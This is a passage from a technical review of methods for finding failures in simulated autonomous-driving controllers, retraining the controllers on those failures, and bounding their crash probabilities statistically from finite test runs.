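Random sampling is the most useful comparison because retraining on its ordinary, uniformly drawn scenarios amounts to continuing the original training. The controller retrained with AMS crashed about 85% less often than the one retrained with random sampling. The table covers only Generation 3, so it doesn't show how the same controllers would have done on these 1,000 scenarios before retraining.

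The ± values are standard deviations over five repetitions of the test with different random seeds. They don't include variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning, because the study trained only one controller for each method. (One version of the text mentions four controllers, but the table lists five.) A second controller trained with AMS might have crashed 10 or 100 times, and the published figures can't rule out either.

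Training luck, or something else unrelated to the search for danger, may have a large effect on the results in the table. Grid search and random sampling both spread their scenarios over the whole range without looking for failures, yet their controllers differ by 146 collisions. Some of that gap may arise because the grid has only nine or ten values for each of the four numbers, and a good part of its points lie at the extremes of the ranges. Still, the gap is larger than the 78 collisions separating AMS from the next best method.

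The number of kinds of failure each method found also doesn't easily explain how the other methods ranked. In the paper's maps of dangerous scenarios, the cross-entropy method settled on a single region, while Bayesian optimization and AMS each found several. Yet Bayesian optimization did slightly worse than the cross-entropy method. With one controller per method, that difference could be chance.

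The choice of test scenarios probably favours some controllers as well. The three methods that produced the test also produced the training libraries for three of the five controllers, so these controllers had trained on similar scenarios. A fairer test would use a search method that none of the five had trained with.

The results support the claim that three rounds of training on scenarios found by a search can produce a controller that crashes much less than one trained equally long on ordinary scenarios. The evidence that AMS is the best search method for finding those scenarios is weaker.

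### The rule-based comparison

IDM, a formula from 2000, completed all 1,000 scenarios without a crash. It had the same braking limit of 4 m/s² as the learned controllers, so they could have avoided every collision by braking earlier or harder. After 1.2 million training steps and three searches, the best learned controller still crashed in 2.7% of the scenarios.

IDM may still crash in other scenarios. The searches targeted weaknesses in the learned controllers, so the test contains only scenarios that were difficult for those controllers. Measuring IDM's own safety would require running the same searches against IDM.

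IDM did crash in a different simulator. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), which uses traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset, reports a collision rate of 2.1% for IDM. Three controllers trained with PPO had rates of 4.4%, 0.5% and 0.0%, with collision penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 respectively. The penalty for leaving the road rose too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the collision penalty. But it does suggest that a learned controller can match or beat IDM, and that a different reward, which Dagdanov and colleagues did not try, might have prevented some of the crashes in their cruise-control study without any search.

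IDM's perfect result is also a little puzzling. The stated ranges include scenarios in which no car limited to braking at 4 m/s² could avoid a crash, such as one where a car at 40 m/s starts 40 metres behind another at 10 m/s. If both starting speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 40 m/s, a crash is unavoidable in about 5.6% of scenarios when the lead car holds its speed, and in about 1.9% when it always accelerates at 4 m/s². One would therefore expect IDM to crash in at least 19 of 1,000 scenarios drawn without any search, and searching for low TTC should find many more. But IDM had no crashes in the test. Either the team removed such scenarios, although the paper describes the selection only as random, or the actual ranges were narrower or the brakes stronger than the paper states.

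IDM was the only controller that never crashed, but its average TTC was lower than that of the learned controllers, which would make it the more dangerous driver by the study's own safety score. A few very bad drives can have little effect on an average, and IDM often closes in on the car ahead before braking in a controlled way. A search that minimises TTC and a library full of low-TTC scenarios may therefore direct some of the training towards situations that were never likely to end in a crash.

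### What the simulation leaves out

The controller receives exact speeds and distances, so it never has to handle faulty measurements. This limitation may matter less than it appears. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, a camera-based driving model, on a benchmark of dangerous scenes. In 95.9% of the collisions, the model had reliably detected the other road user but then planned badly. The result covers only one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that decisions are worth testing separately from perception.

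The lack of other traffic is a more serious limitation. With no third car, nobody can cut in, and the controller can brake as hard as possible without being hit from behind. The car also can't steer around an obstacle. The lead car moves smoothly towards a single target speed, so a controller that does well here could still be vulnerable to a lead car that repeatedly speeds up and slows down, as Kuutti and colleagues' adversary learned to do.

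The search is also unusually easy because it covers only four numbers. With 8,192 runs, even random sampling covers the space fairly well. Dagdanov and colleagues named steering and scenarios with more vehicles as their next steps. The scenarios come from a uniform distribution rather than from recorded traffic, so the 27 collisions and any failure probability calculated in the study can't be read as a crash rate on the road.

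### Adding a second controller instead

Some of the same researchers tried another kind of repair in *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022), which left the original controller unchanged and trained a separate one to take over where the original fails. The original had learned by imitating a rule-based autopilot in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. It used a camera image to decide when to brake, while simple formulas handled the steering.

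The team ran this controller on every route of one CARLA town and recorded where it failed. They randomly picked one failure of a common type, in which a stationary vehicle blocks the road, and rebuilt it as a short scenario. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second controller on this scenario in changing weather, starting 3 to 10 metres from where the original failure occurred. This controller could brake, stay in its lane or change lanes. The team also trained another network, the policy classifier, to choose which controller should drive at each moment, using the camera image and other sensor data. In principle, each new failure adds another controller, and the classifier is retrained from scratch.

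With just one added controller, the system completed 15% more of its routes on average than the closest competing method, and its driving score was 3% better. Part of the gain presumably comes from the new ability to change lanes, which no amount of training would have given the original controller. Training and testing took place in the same town, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar streets.

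Keeping the controllers separate preserves what the original does well. Retraining a single network on emergency braking can also change how it drives in ordinary traffic, because all its behaviour depends on the same weights. But the classifier can also fail. If it misses a blocked road, the specialist never takes over, and if it detects one where there is none, the car may change lanes unnecessarily. A tester would have to search for failures of the whole system, including those that occur when it switches controllers.

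*DeFIX* also penalizes crashes much more heavily than the cruise-control study does. It subtracts 1,500 points for a collision, as much as the controller earns for its speed in 150 steps at 10 m/s. In the cruise-control study, two steps of good driving can offset the penalty. The rewards have different terms, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast shows how much freedom designers have in setting the penalty.

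### Replication and later work

The cruise-control study was peer-reviewed and appeared at ICRA, a major robotics conference, in 2023. Its code is public, but it appears not to have been independently replicated. In March 2026, Istanbul Technical University's research portal showed three Scopus citations for the study. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025), which presents a framework for testing automated vehicles in unusual situations, cites it. The lead author, Resul Dagdanov, finished a master's thesis on the same theme in 2023 and then began a doctorate on human trust in robots, according to his University of Technology Sydney profile page.

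The general idea has held up well despite the small number of citations. Seyam and colleagues retrained two end-to-end planners, each on dangerous scenes generated against it. The collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, and ordinary driving was largely unaffected. When DiffusionDrive trained on scenes generated against SparseDrive instead, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for its own scenes. This supports the cruise-control study's decision to search again after each round of training and favour the newest library, since a retrained controller is in effect a different controller with different weaknesses.

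*RefineDrive* (2026) applies a similar cycle to a driving model that combines vision and language, but stores only failures, which are collisions for which the model was at fault and departures from the drivable area. It first trains the model on corrected versions of these drives and then continues with reinforcement learning. This avoids training on harmless scenarios, but it also discards the near misses.

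*SPHINX* (2026) warns that retraining on generated scenarios can improve performance on a narrow set of cases without correcting the weakness behind them. For example, a cruise controller might learn to brake early whenever it starts 40 metres behind a slow car, but still react too late when the gap closes gradually from 100 metres.

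## Choosing which failures to train on

The cruise-control study added every scenario from its searches to its training libraries, so the controller retrained on harmless drives as well as dangerous ones. Later methods create dangerous scenarios tailored to the current controller, and some also estimate which of these the controller can learn from.

### Max-min training

Adversarial training sets a scenario generator against the controller. The generator looks for scenarios $x$ in which the controller's return $J(\theta, x)$ is low, and the controller then trains on them:

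$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G_\psi}\big[J(\theta,x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights and $\psi$ for the settings of the generator $G$. The two sides take turns, so the attacks change as the controller improves.

Taken literally, this objective favours crashes that nobody could prevent. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such crashes give the controller no useful learning signal and push it towards excessive caution. Suppose the controller loses 100 points for a crash, and the generator sends a car into its side too fast to avoid. Braking, steering and accelerating all score about −100, so the controller learns nothing about which action to choose.

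A controller can become too cautious if it trains on a scenario where the car can avoid a crash only by giving up its journey. If staying put returns 0 and setting off returns −100, the controller learns to stay put. It may then also stay put at an ordinary junction that looks the same at first.

### Closed-loop Adversarial Training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, made attacks cheap enough to generate throughout training. Their method, Closed-loop Adversarial Training (CAT), starts from nine-second scenes in Waymo's public dataset of recorded traffic. It keeps the first second and changes the path of one other vehicle over the remaining eight:

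1. A motion-prediction network proposes 32 paths that the vehicle could plausibly take, each with a probability $P_i$.
2. The algorithm compares each path with the controller's last five drives through the scene and finds the first time step $k_{ij}$ at which path $i$ and drive $j$ would collide.
3. It gives each path the score $P_i \sum_j P_j\, 0.99^{k_{ij}}$, where $P_j$ is the probability of drive $j$ under the controller that produced it. Drives without a collision add nothing.
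4. The other vehicle follows the path with the highest score while the controller drives the scene and learns from it.

Suppose one path has a probability of 0.2 and leads to a collision in one of the five drives, while another has a probability of 0.05 and leads to a collision in all five. If the drives have equal weights that add up to 1 and each collision happens at step 30, the scores are about 0.030 and 0.037. CAT picks the second path, which is less common in traffic but more likely to cause a collision with a car using this controller.

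Generating an attack takes about 3 seconds, while an earlier method with similar success rates takes two and a half minutes. But the attacking vehicle's path is fixed before the drive begins, so it never brakes to prevent the crash, though a human driver probably would.

Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, first with the recorded traffic and then with CAT's attacks.

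| Training scenarios | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completed, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks generated before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

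Training on the hand-written attacks reduced crashes but also cut the distance covered in recorded traffic by about ten percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the controller becoming too cautious. Attacks aimed at the current controller worked better than attacks prepared in advance against the recorded human drive.

Even the best controller crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes. Some of these crashes may come from the replay, since recorded vehicles keep to their paths even if the controlled car drives differently from the original human driver. IDM, which had no collisions in the cruise-control test, crashed in 34% of the unmodified scenes.

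### Steering attacks towards avoidable crashes

CAT doesn't check whether the controller could have avoided the collision. AlignADV, a framework Mei and colleagues published in June 2026, adds this check by running a rule-based expert through the scenario. The expert is given every other vehicle's future path. It brakes for predicted collisions ahead or to the side, and accelerates away from a vehicle approaching from behind if the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as avoidable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision. The route requirement excludes scenarios in which a car can avoid a collision only by stopping.

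The generator then learns from the expert's results through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models. For each scene, the generator proposes 32 paths, and the expert drives against each one. The training data consist of pairs, with an avoidable path $\tau_w$ as the winner and an unavoidable path $\tau_l$ as the loser. DPO adjusts the generator to minimise

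$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{G_\psi(\tau_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \beta \log\frac{G_\psi(\tau_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right),$$

where $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ (here 0.05) controls how closely the new generator stays to the original. The loss falls as the generator makes the winner more probable, and the loser less probable, than they were originally. If all 32 paths are unavoidable, the winner is one that lets the expert get further along its route. Scenes in which all 32 are avoidable aren't used.

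This tuning reduced unavoidable paths from 606 to 20, or from about 4% of the total to 0.1%. The average minimum TTC stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the scenarios were about as dangerous as before. Unavoidable paths were uncommon even before the tuning, although they may have made up a larger share of the attacks used in training, because CAT selects the paths most likely to cause a collision.

The expert can use its access to future events to brake before another driver has begun to cut in. No real controller could do this reliably, so the expert may class a crash as avoidable when in practice it isn't. It may also class a crash as unavoidable when swerving would have prevented it, because it steers only to follow its lane.

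### Sampling by predicted success

AlignADV also chooses which scenarios to use next. A second network predicts the probability $\hat{p}$ that the current controller will succeed in a scenario, without running it. Part of its input is a "behavioral fingerprint", the controller's steering and acceleration in 149 standard traffic situations. The network also receives the actions the current controller would take at 20 moments from an earlier version's drive through the scenario, along with estimates of how well those actions would turn out.

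The probability that a scenario is selected is proportional to $1-\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is its predicted probability of success. A scenario with a $\hat{p}$ of 20% is eight times as likely to be selected as one with a $\hat{p}$ of 90%. This rule would give the greatest weight to scenarios that no controller could survive, so the avoidability filter has to remove them.

The predictions were right 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases where the network was most confident of failure, the controller failed 88.5% of the time. Removing the fingerprint lowered these figures only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%.

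Mei and colleagues trained controllers on 382 Waymo scenes for up to a million steps and tested them on 98 others. In the table, "normal" means recorded traffic. The last four methods all use avoidable attacks and differ only in how they select scenarios.

| Training method | Crash rate, normal | Route completed, normal | Crash rate, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial | Steps to a normal crash rate below 16% |
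|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% | not reached |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% | 950,002 |
| Random selection | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% | 692,842 |
| Fixed difficulty ratings | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% | 876,497 |
| Past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% | 913,249 |
| Predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% | 564,274 |

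AlignADV crashed 26% less often than CAT in normal traffic and 12% less often in adversarial traffic, and it completed more of its routes in both. Most of the improvement in normal traffic came from the sampling, while the avoidability filter contributed slightly more than the sampling in adversarial traffic. The relative contributions are uncertain because the standard deviations between training runs range from 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points for these methods. Selection by fixed difficulty ratings did worse than random selection in adversarial traffic.

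The 40.6% saving in training steps depends on the choice of a 16% crash rate as the threshold. CAT reached that threshold only near the end of its training, and its final crash rate was 15.95%. An easier threshold might have shown a smaller saving, and the saving for reaching 75% route completion was 32.1%. The step count also excludes preparation such as tuning the generator and running many saved controllers to train the predictor.

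### Repairing a controller around its failures

Counterexample-guided refinement is meant to change a controller's behaviour only near the failures found (counterexamples), whereas adversarial training can change it everywhere. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) start with a trained controller and search for drives that break a safety rule. In each failed drive, they find the first state in which the controller's decision breaks the rule. They then train a temporary second controller, starting just before that state, to avoid the failure. Finally, they use small PPO updates to move the original controller's actions in those situations towards the second controller's.

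Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta rejected having the second controller take over whenever danger approaches, which is roughly what the added controller does in *DeFIX*. They reasoned that the original controller would then not learn to find its own, possibly more rewarding, way around the danger.

They tested the method on four simulated control problems, none of which involved driving. A two-legged walking robot trained from scratch with a penalty for breaking the safety rule failed 45 times in the search. One trained only on failures failed 145 times, including in ways the original had not. The search found no failures after refinement. Training only on failures also raised the pendulum's count from 89 to 102, but reduced failures in the other two problems. According to the text, none of the refined controllers failed, but the results table still lists 89 failures for the pendulum.

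The team's later paper, *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey), extends the method to several interacting controllers. This setting is closer to real traffic, where repairing one car's behaviour changes the situations the others face.

Repair may never finish, because fixing one failure can create another. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the general cycle of finding failures, removing them and searching again. The controller is safe if the cycle ends because a formal verifier finds no more failures, but a black-box search can stop finding failures while some remain.

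### Explaining failures before generating new ones

A collision shows that a controller failed but not why. The controller may have detected the other car too late, or detected it and accelerated anyway, and each fault requires different training. *SPHINX* argues that a generator rewarded only for collisions can't distinguish these cases and may converge on a few attacks that are easy to produce.

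The *SPHINX* method first diagnoses each failure. It measures which parts of the camera image influenced the controller's decision, how much of that influence came from irrelevant areas such as the sky, how uncertain the decision was and how erratically the commands changed. A vision-language model turns these measurements into a written diagnosis, and a language model then designs scenarios that target the diagnosed problem. For example, if the car reacted too late to oncoming traffic, the new scenarios require it to recognise oncoming vehicles early.

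*SPHINX* reports consistent improvements over existing generators on several driving models. Its diagnoses require access to the network's internals, so it isn't a black-box method. A language model can also write a convincing but wrong diagnosis, and the new scenarios would then train the controller on a problem it doesn't have.

### Forgetting and over-caution

Training on attacks can make a controller worse at ordinary driving. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a controller trained with CAT averaged 6.9 m/s in adversarial tests, compared with 8.8 m/s for one trained only on recorded traffic. The CAT-trained controller crashed less (37% against 44%) but completed less of its route (58% against 62%). The evidence is mixed, since CAT training increased route completion in adversarial tests in both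 the original CAT study and the AlignADV study.

Nie and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting with a *curriculum*, a planned order of training scenarios. Their generator, SAGE, blends the weights of two networks, one tuned for aggressive attacks and one for realistic driving. During training, they gradually increased the aggressive network's share of the blend and the frequency of attacks. The resulting controller averaged 9.0 m/s, completed 69% of its route, and had a crash rate of 31%.

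AlignADV also introduces attacks gradually. The chance that a drive uses a newly generated attack rises from zero to 90% by the halfway point of training, then stays there. Although less than a tenth of the later drives use unmodified traffic, the controller did better in normal traffic than one trained only on normal traffic. It may forget little about normal driving because each attack alters a recorded scene but leaves the road unchanged.

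Steadily increasing the danger may not be the best curriculum. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on each set of scenarios for 25,000 steps, kept the sets that produced the best drivers and combined them to make new ones. After 12 rounds, they condensed the winning sets into six stages, in this order: dense car-following, smooth control, fast traffic, difficult road layouts, safe spacing and calm driving. Ending with easy traffic may help the controller retain ordinary skills. The comparison did not include the same stages in a different order, so it doesn't show how much the order matters.

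### Overfitting to one attacker

A controller can learn to survive one generator's attacks without becoming safer in general, so Nie and colleagues tested each controller against three generators. The table gives the collision rates.

| Trained on | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| Rule-based attacks | 35% | 29% | 33% |
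| CAT attacks | 30% | 39% | 37% |
| SAGE attacks | 31% | 33% | 31% |

Each attack-trained controller outperformed the others against its own generator, though CAT's lead over SAGE on CAT attacks is well within the variation between runs. Against every attacker, all three beat the controller trained on recorded traffic, so some of what they learned carried over to attacks from other generators. SAGE's results varied least, perhaps because its training included both mild and aggressive attacks.

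### Testing with the training generator

The same table shows how the choice of test can inflate a result. Compared with training on recorded traffic, CAT training lowered the collision rate by 16 percentage points against CAT's own attacks, but by only about 7 points against attacks from the other two generators. The 15-point improvement in the original study also came from a test with CAT attacks, and in recorded traffic the improvement was 6.5 points. Mei and colleagues don't name the generator behind their adversarial tests, so their results in normal traffic are easier to interpret.

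Ye and colleagues used only recorded traffic for their final tests. They gave each method 300,000 steps and trained five controllers with it. On 100 Waymo scenes, the collision rate was 18.2% after training on recorded traffic, 16.2% with CAT and 13.2% with the six-stage strategy. On 83 scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, the rates in the same order were 22.2%, 20.0% and 21.9%. The six-stage strategy had the highest success rate on both datasets, but on nuScenes this was mainly because its controllers left the road less often.

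CAT's gain of 2 points is smaller than in the earlier studies, possibly because the training was shorter. In the AlignADV study, CAT needed about 950,000 steps to bring its crash rate below 16%. These later comparisons are also not fully independent, because Jian Sun of Tongji University co-authored the AlignADV, SAGE and six-stage studies, each of which proposes an alternative to CAT.

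## What a finite number of test runs can guarantee

A controller that has completed thousands of simulated drives without a crash may still crash on the next one. Statistical methods can put an upper bound on that probability, but only if the test runs meet certain conditions.

### No failures in N runs

A tester draws $N$ scenarios independently from the base distribution, and the controller survives them all. If its failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$, which becomes very small when $p$ is large. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that gives a clean record a chance of exactly 5%:

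$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. In the cruise-control study, Dagdanov and colleagues gave each search 8,192 runs of up to 25 seconds. If a controller completed that many random 25-second runs without a crash, its failure probability would be below 0.037% per run with 95% confidence. That still allows one crash in about 2,700 runs, or one in 19 hours of such driving, which is a third of the 57 hours tested. The fraction is the same for a crash-free test of any length.

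"95% confidence" means that a tester who uses this method on many controllers will, on average, set the bound too low for at most 5% of them. To state the probability that this particular controller is safe, the tester needs a Bayesian calculation, which Corso and colleagues describe as starting from a belief about the failure probability and updating it after each run. If every value of $p$ is equally plausible at the start, 8,192 runs without a failure again give a bound of 0.037%. A tester with good reason to distrust the controller would start from a more pessimistic belief and get a higher bound.

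The bound can depend heavily on the formula used. Corso and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, $2e^{-2Np^2}$, for the case where no run fails. With 8,192 runs, it gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure probability, about 40 times the exact figure. Hoeffding's inequality is valid, but it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

In the 2026 truck study by Warner and colleagues, 2,000 random cut-in runs produced no crashes. With 95% confidence, the planner's failure probability in those cut-ins was therefore below 0.15%, even though the study's search methods did find crashes.

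Safety targets for real traffic are far stricter. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate needed to match an average German driver at below one per 100,000 hours. Showing this through accident-free driving would take 300,000 hours, or 43 million runs of 25 seconds.

### When some runs fail

If $k$ of the $N$ runs fail, the exact upper bound $p_U$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

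$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{N-i} = 0.05.$$

For 8,192 runs of 25 seconds, it gives the following results.

| Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound | Crash frequency the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.037% | one in 19 hours |
| 1 | 0.012% | 0.058% | one in 12 hours |
| 3 | 0.037% | 0.095% | one in 7.3 hours |
| 10 | 0.122% | 0.207% | one in 3.4 hours |

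A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The controller retrained with AMS failed in an average of 27 out of 1,000 runs, which gives an interval of 1.8% to 3.9% for its failure rate. This interval applies only to scenarios selected in the same way as those 1,000, which came from searches for low TTC.

Even for those scenarios, the interval is probably too narrow. If the runs were independent, the number of collisions would vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 5, but Dagdanov and colleagues report 12. The other four controllers also varied more than independent runs would. Something connected to the random seed apparently changed the outcome of many runs at once, so the 1,000 runs provided less information than 1,000 independent runs would have.

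### The RAND mileage calculation

The same arithmetic applies to miles on a public road. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US policy research organization RAND, used it to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark was human drivers' safety record for 2013. The table gives the miles needed, all at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
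|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are 3 divided by the human death rate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. With the 11 billion miles in the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, it would pass only half the time. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

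Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because they were calculated as if the human rate were fixed and exactly known. But many injuries go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. That scenario is now dated, as Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, approaching the smallest of the figures for deaths. The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 2025 German-target paper, points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Strigini still accepts the conclusion that mileage alone takes very long to establish safety. A company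 that updates its software during those miles is adding up the records of different controllers.

Popov and colleagues try to reduce the amount of driving needed to assess safety. Their model splits a journey into eight conditions, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going fast and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They use recorded human driving to estimate how often cars move from one condition to another. The model combines these estimates with the chance that the car overlooks a hazard or responds badly, and calculates the probability of an accident over a long period. In their example, safety varied between driving conditions, and some of the car's components affected it much more than others.

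Overlooked hazards are much more common than accidents, so a company can measure them with far less data. The result then depends on whether the model has the right structure, and partly on very few observations. For example, Popov and colleagues' dataset contains 2,870 examples of one change of condition but only two of another.

### Scenarios chosen by a search

The $3/N$ bound requires independent draws from the base distribution. A search instead uses earlier results to choose scenarios, and it chooses dangerous ones far more often than they occur in traffic. For the 25,000 crash-free episodes of Kuutti and colleagues' adversary, the formula gives 0.012%, but this does not bound the crash rate in traffic. The adversary kept learning, so the mix of scenarios kept changing. Ordinary drivers may also be much less dangerous than the adversary, or may do something it never tried.

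A tester can still get a bound by testing on unusually dangerous scenarios, if they fix a sampling distribution $q$ in advance and draw scenarios independently from it. If no scenario is more than $M$ times as common in traffic as under $q$, the failure probability in traffic is at most $M$ times that under $q$. $N$ runs without a failure then give a bound of $3M/N$ on the failure probability in traffic.

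The tester can keep $M$ small by drawing each run with equal probability from the base distribution or from a fixed distribution of dangerous scenarios. No scenario is then more than twice as common in traffic as in the test, so the bound is $6/N$. This is twice the ordinary bound, but about half of the runs now target dangerous scenarios. If the search adapts to earlier results, the tester should keep a separate set of random runs and calculate the bound from those alone.

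### A new controller after every retraining

A test result applies only to the weights the controller had when it was tested. Retraining changes those weights, so test runs without failures for Generation 0 do not bound the failure probability of Generation 1.

Rerunning the old scenarios doesn't give a valid bound if the new controller has trained on them. A controller that crashes in 1% of random scenarios will crash about 82 times in 8,192 runs. In the worst case, retraining fixes only those 82 scenarios. The controller then passes all 8,192, and the formula gives a bound of 0.037%, although the true failure probability is still close to 1%. Retraining usually lowers the failure probability more than this, but rerunning the old scenarios doesn't measure by how much.

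Norden and colleagues warn that testing regularly updated systems on a fixed set of scenarios leads to overfitting and "false confidence in safety". Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) similarly criticize standard tests for driver-assistance systems in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, saying the tests become "hackable" when every new version faces the same predetermined cases.

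An old set of scenarios can still be used for testing if it has not influenced the controller. In the cruise-control study, the 8,192 randomly sampled scenarios were a fair test of the controller generation that drove them, under a uniform base distribution. Once they entered the training library, they were no longer a fair test of later generations. The scenarios found by AMS were never a random sample.

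### Correcting for several generations

A tester who calculates a 95% bound for each of four generations has four chances of getting one wrong. The chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 20%. To keep it at 5%, the tester divides the 5% equally among the $G$ generations, so that a clean record gives

$$p < \frac{\ln(G/0.05)}{N} \approx \frac{3 + \ln G}{N}.$$

With 8,192 crash-free runs for each of Generations 0 to 3, correcting for the four generations raises the upper bound on the crash rate from 0.037% to 0.053% per run, or from one crash in 19 hours to one in 13. For 100 generations, the bound would be 0.093%. The correction is therefore a smaller burden than the fresh runs that every generation needs.

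If nobody knows how many generations there will be, the tester can allow the $k$th test an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities sum to at most 5%.

The correction matters most when developers keep retraining until a controller passes. A controller whose failure probability is $3/N$ has a 5% chance of completing $N$ test runs without a failure. If developers test 20 such controllers, each on new scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team that decides in advance to test only its final controller needs no correction.

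Testers can reuse one secret set of scenarios, provided they decide the maximum number of attempts in advance, tell the developers only whether each controller passed, and stop at the first pass. Until then, the developers have only been told that each controller failed, so they could have planned the whole sequence of controllers beforehand, and the scenarios have not influenced it. Once the developers learn which scenarios caused the crashes, the testers need a new set.

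### Importance-sampling intervals that are too narrow

The usual 95% interval around an importance-sampling estimate extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. This interval can be far too narrow if the runs miss an important kind of failure, as in the earlier gentle-braking example.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the interval can look precise and be badly wrong. In its example, each scenario is described by one number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the number is very high or very low. The tester knows only about the failures at high values and centres the sampling distribution on them.

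Suppose the system fails above 4 and below −3.6. The failure probability is then 0.019%, mostly from values below −3.6. With 10,000 runs drawn from a bell curve centred on 4, the estimate will be about 0.0032%, a sixth of the true value, with an interval from 0.0030% to 0.0033%. A single run below −3.6 would expose the error because its weight would be more than five billion, but the chance of seeing one in 10,000 runs is less than one in a billion.

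Corso and colleagues list large weights as a sign of a poor sampling distribution, but the tester in this example sees none, because no run lands in the missing region. They also mention combining the estimate with one from plain random sampling, which limits the error if the sampling distribution is bad.

Arief and colleagues found the same problem in a test that used 30,000 runs and described each scenario with two numbers. The cross-entropy method with one bell curve found only one of two failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. It did well with two bell curves. AMS estimates were 30–40% too low. These failures were far rarer than any in a driving test (about four in $10^{24}$ at one setting), so the errors may not be the same size in driving tests. An earlier paper on the approach, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated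 Evaluation* (2020), warned of "unnoticed systematic underestimation".

### Certificates for rare-event estimators

Arief and colleagues offer a *certificate*, a proof that an estimator is accurate enough without needing a huge number of runs. The full version requires the estimate $\hat{p}$ to be close to the true failure probability $p$. That is hard to prove for a black box, so they settle for a relaxed version, in which the estimate may be too high but is unlikely to be much too low:

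$$P\big(\hat{p} < (1-\epsilon)\,p\big) \le \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 10% too low. The number of runs may grow no faster than a power of $\log(1/p)$, whereas random sampling needs a number of runs proportional to $1/p$.

The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. For a cruise controller, the closing speed and the lead car's braking rate might describe the scenario. If the controller is safe at a closing speed of 10 m/s with the lead car braking at 4 m/s², it must also be safe in every scenario where both values are lower. Each safe run therefore shows that a whole rectangle of scenarios is safe. The method treats everything outside these rectangles as a failure and estimates the probability of that larger region, so any error overstates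 the risk.

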